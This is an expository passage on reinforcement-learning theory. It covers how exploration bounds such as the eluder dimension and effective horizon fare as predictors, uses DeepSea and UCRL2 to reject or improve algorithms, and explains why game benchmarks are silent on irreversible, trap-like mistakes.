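Bounds that count states are clearly unrealistic as predictions of performance, because a capable agent does well in states it has never visited. Measures such as the eluder dimension avoid counting states, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys several that theorists developed between 2017 and 2021. But these measures are hard to apply to the agents people actually use. The eluder dimension can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, as Conserva and colleagues note, so nearly every common environment would look hopeless by that measure. The decision-estimation coefficient, another general measure, may be finite in such environments, but nobody can compute it in practice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) says that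 deep reinforcement learning relies on a variety of heuristics for exploration instead.

Theory can describe capable agents. The effective horizon is a theoretical quantity supported by a theorem, and it predicted PPO's performance far better than the older bounds did. Those bounds predicted poorly because they describe an environment by its size.

### Using a bound to reject an algorithm

Bounds can also be useful without being tight. Kosoy's sanity test requires only that an algorithm's regret vanish in environments where every action is recoverable. DeepSea shows how such a test can work. A DeepSea pyramid with 20 rows has 210 states. An agent that moves at random reaches the bottom right corner once in about 524,000 descents, which takes some 10 million steps. A systematic explorer in this deterministic environment needs at most S·A·T, or 8,400 steps. Both figures are rough, but they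 differ by three orders of magnitude, which is enough to show that the random explorer has a serious weakness.

The sanity test can reject an algorithm based on its long-run behaviour, but passing it is weak evidence that the algorithm is useful. UCRL2 has a regret bound and would pass the test, yet it did badly on DeepSea in the half million steps it was given.

A designer also has to choose which cases count as easy. PPO and DQN solved most of the 155 environments, but a test that covered every small MDP would reject them, because random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that exploration guided by novelty bonuses beats random noise in a few hard tasks, but that the two do about equally well on average over a wider range. The few hard tasks still matter for an agent that may meet any task, and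 they also occur outside toy problems. *POPE* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems. Standard methods of encouraging exploration made only a few of the problems solvable, while the model's output became increasingly random. A model that almost never finds a right answer is in much the same position as the agent with the harder lock.

Proofs also show which part of an algorithm causes its losses. UCRL2's doubling rule, for example, makes the agent take longer to abandon a bad policy as its counts grow. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies these periods of poor play and replaces the rule. In experiments on small ergodic MDPs, the change lowered UCRL2's regret and made it vary less between runs. The new algorithm is guaranteed to keep bad periods short on average, though a single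 one may still be long. The analysis led to a better algorithm, even though none of the bounds involved would have predicted its regret accurately.

### Why these tests are silent on irreversible harm

In the tests on games, an agent that makes a fatal mistake loses at most the rest of the episode. Colosseum includes long runs without resets, but in those runs the agent can always get back to where it was. In its version of a frozen lake, an agent that falls through the ice returns to the starting point. One family of grids contains an irreversible action, opening a door that nobody can close again, but that action does no harm, and the runs without resets don't include this family.

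The good results for random exploration depend heavily on the agent being able to restart. The bound of 180 million steps for GORP in Freeway amounts to 3.7 million episodes. If each random action carried a 1% risk of permanent ruin, an agent with a single life would have about a 60% chance of surviving a 50-step episode, and would more likely than not be ruined by the end of the second episode. The effective horizon could be just as short in such an environment, because it measures only how many trials the agent needs, and GORP assumes that every trial starts afresh.

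Typical environments are easier than the worst case when rewards give early signs of progress, as with the second lock, but this does not show that traps are milder in practice. An agent can avoid a trap it has never entered only if something warns it beforehand, and none of these benchmarks measures how often real traps come with such a warning. The grids on which Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee did contain traps, but the experiment compared different agents' rewards without checking them against any bound. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* describes exploration that is stable, safe and efficient all at once as still an open problem.
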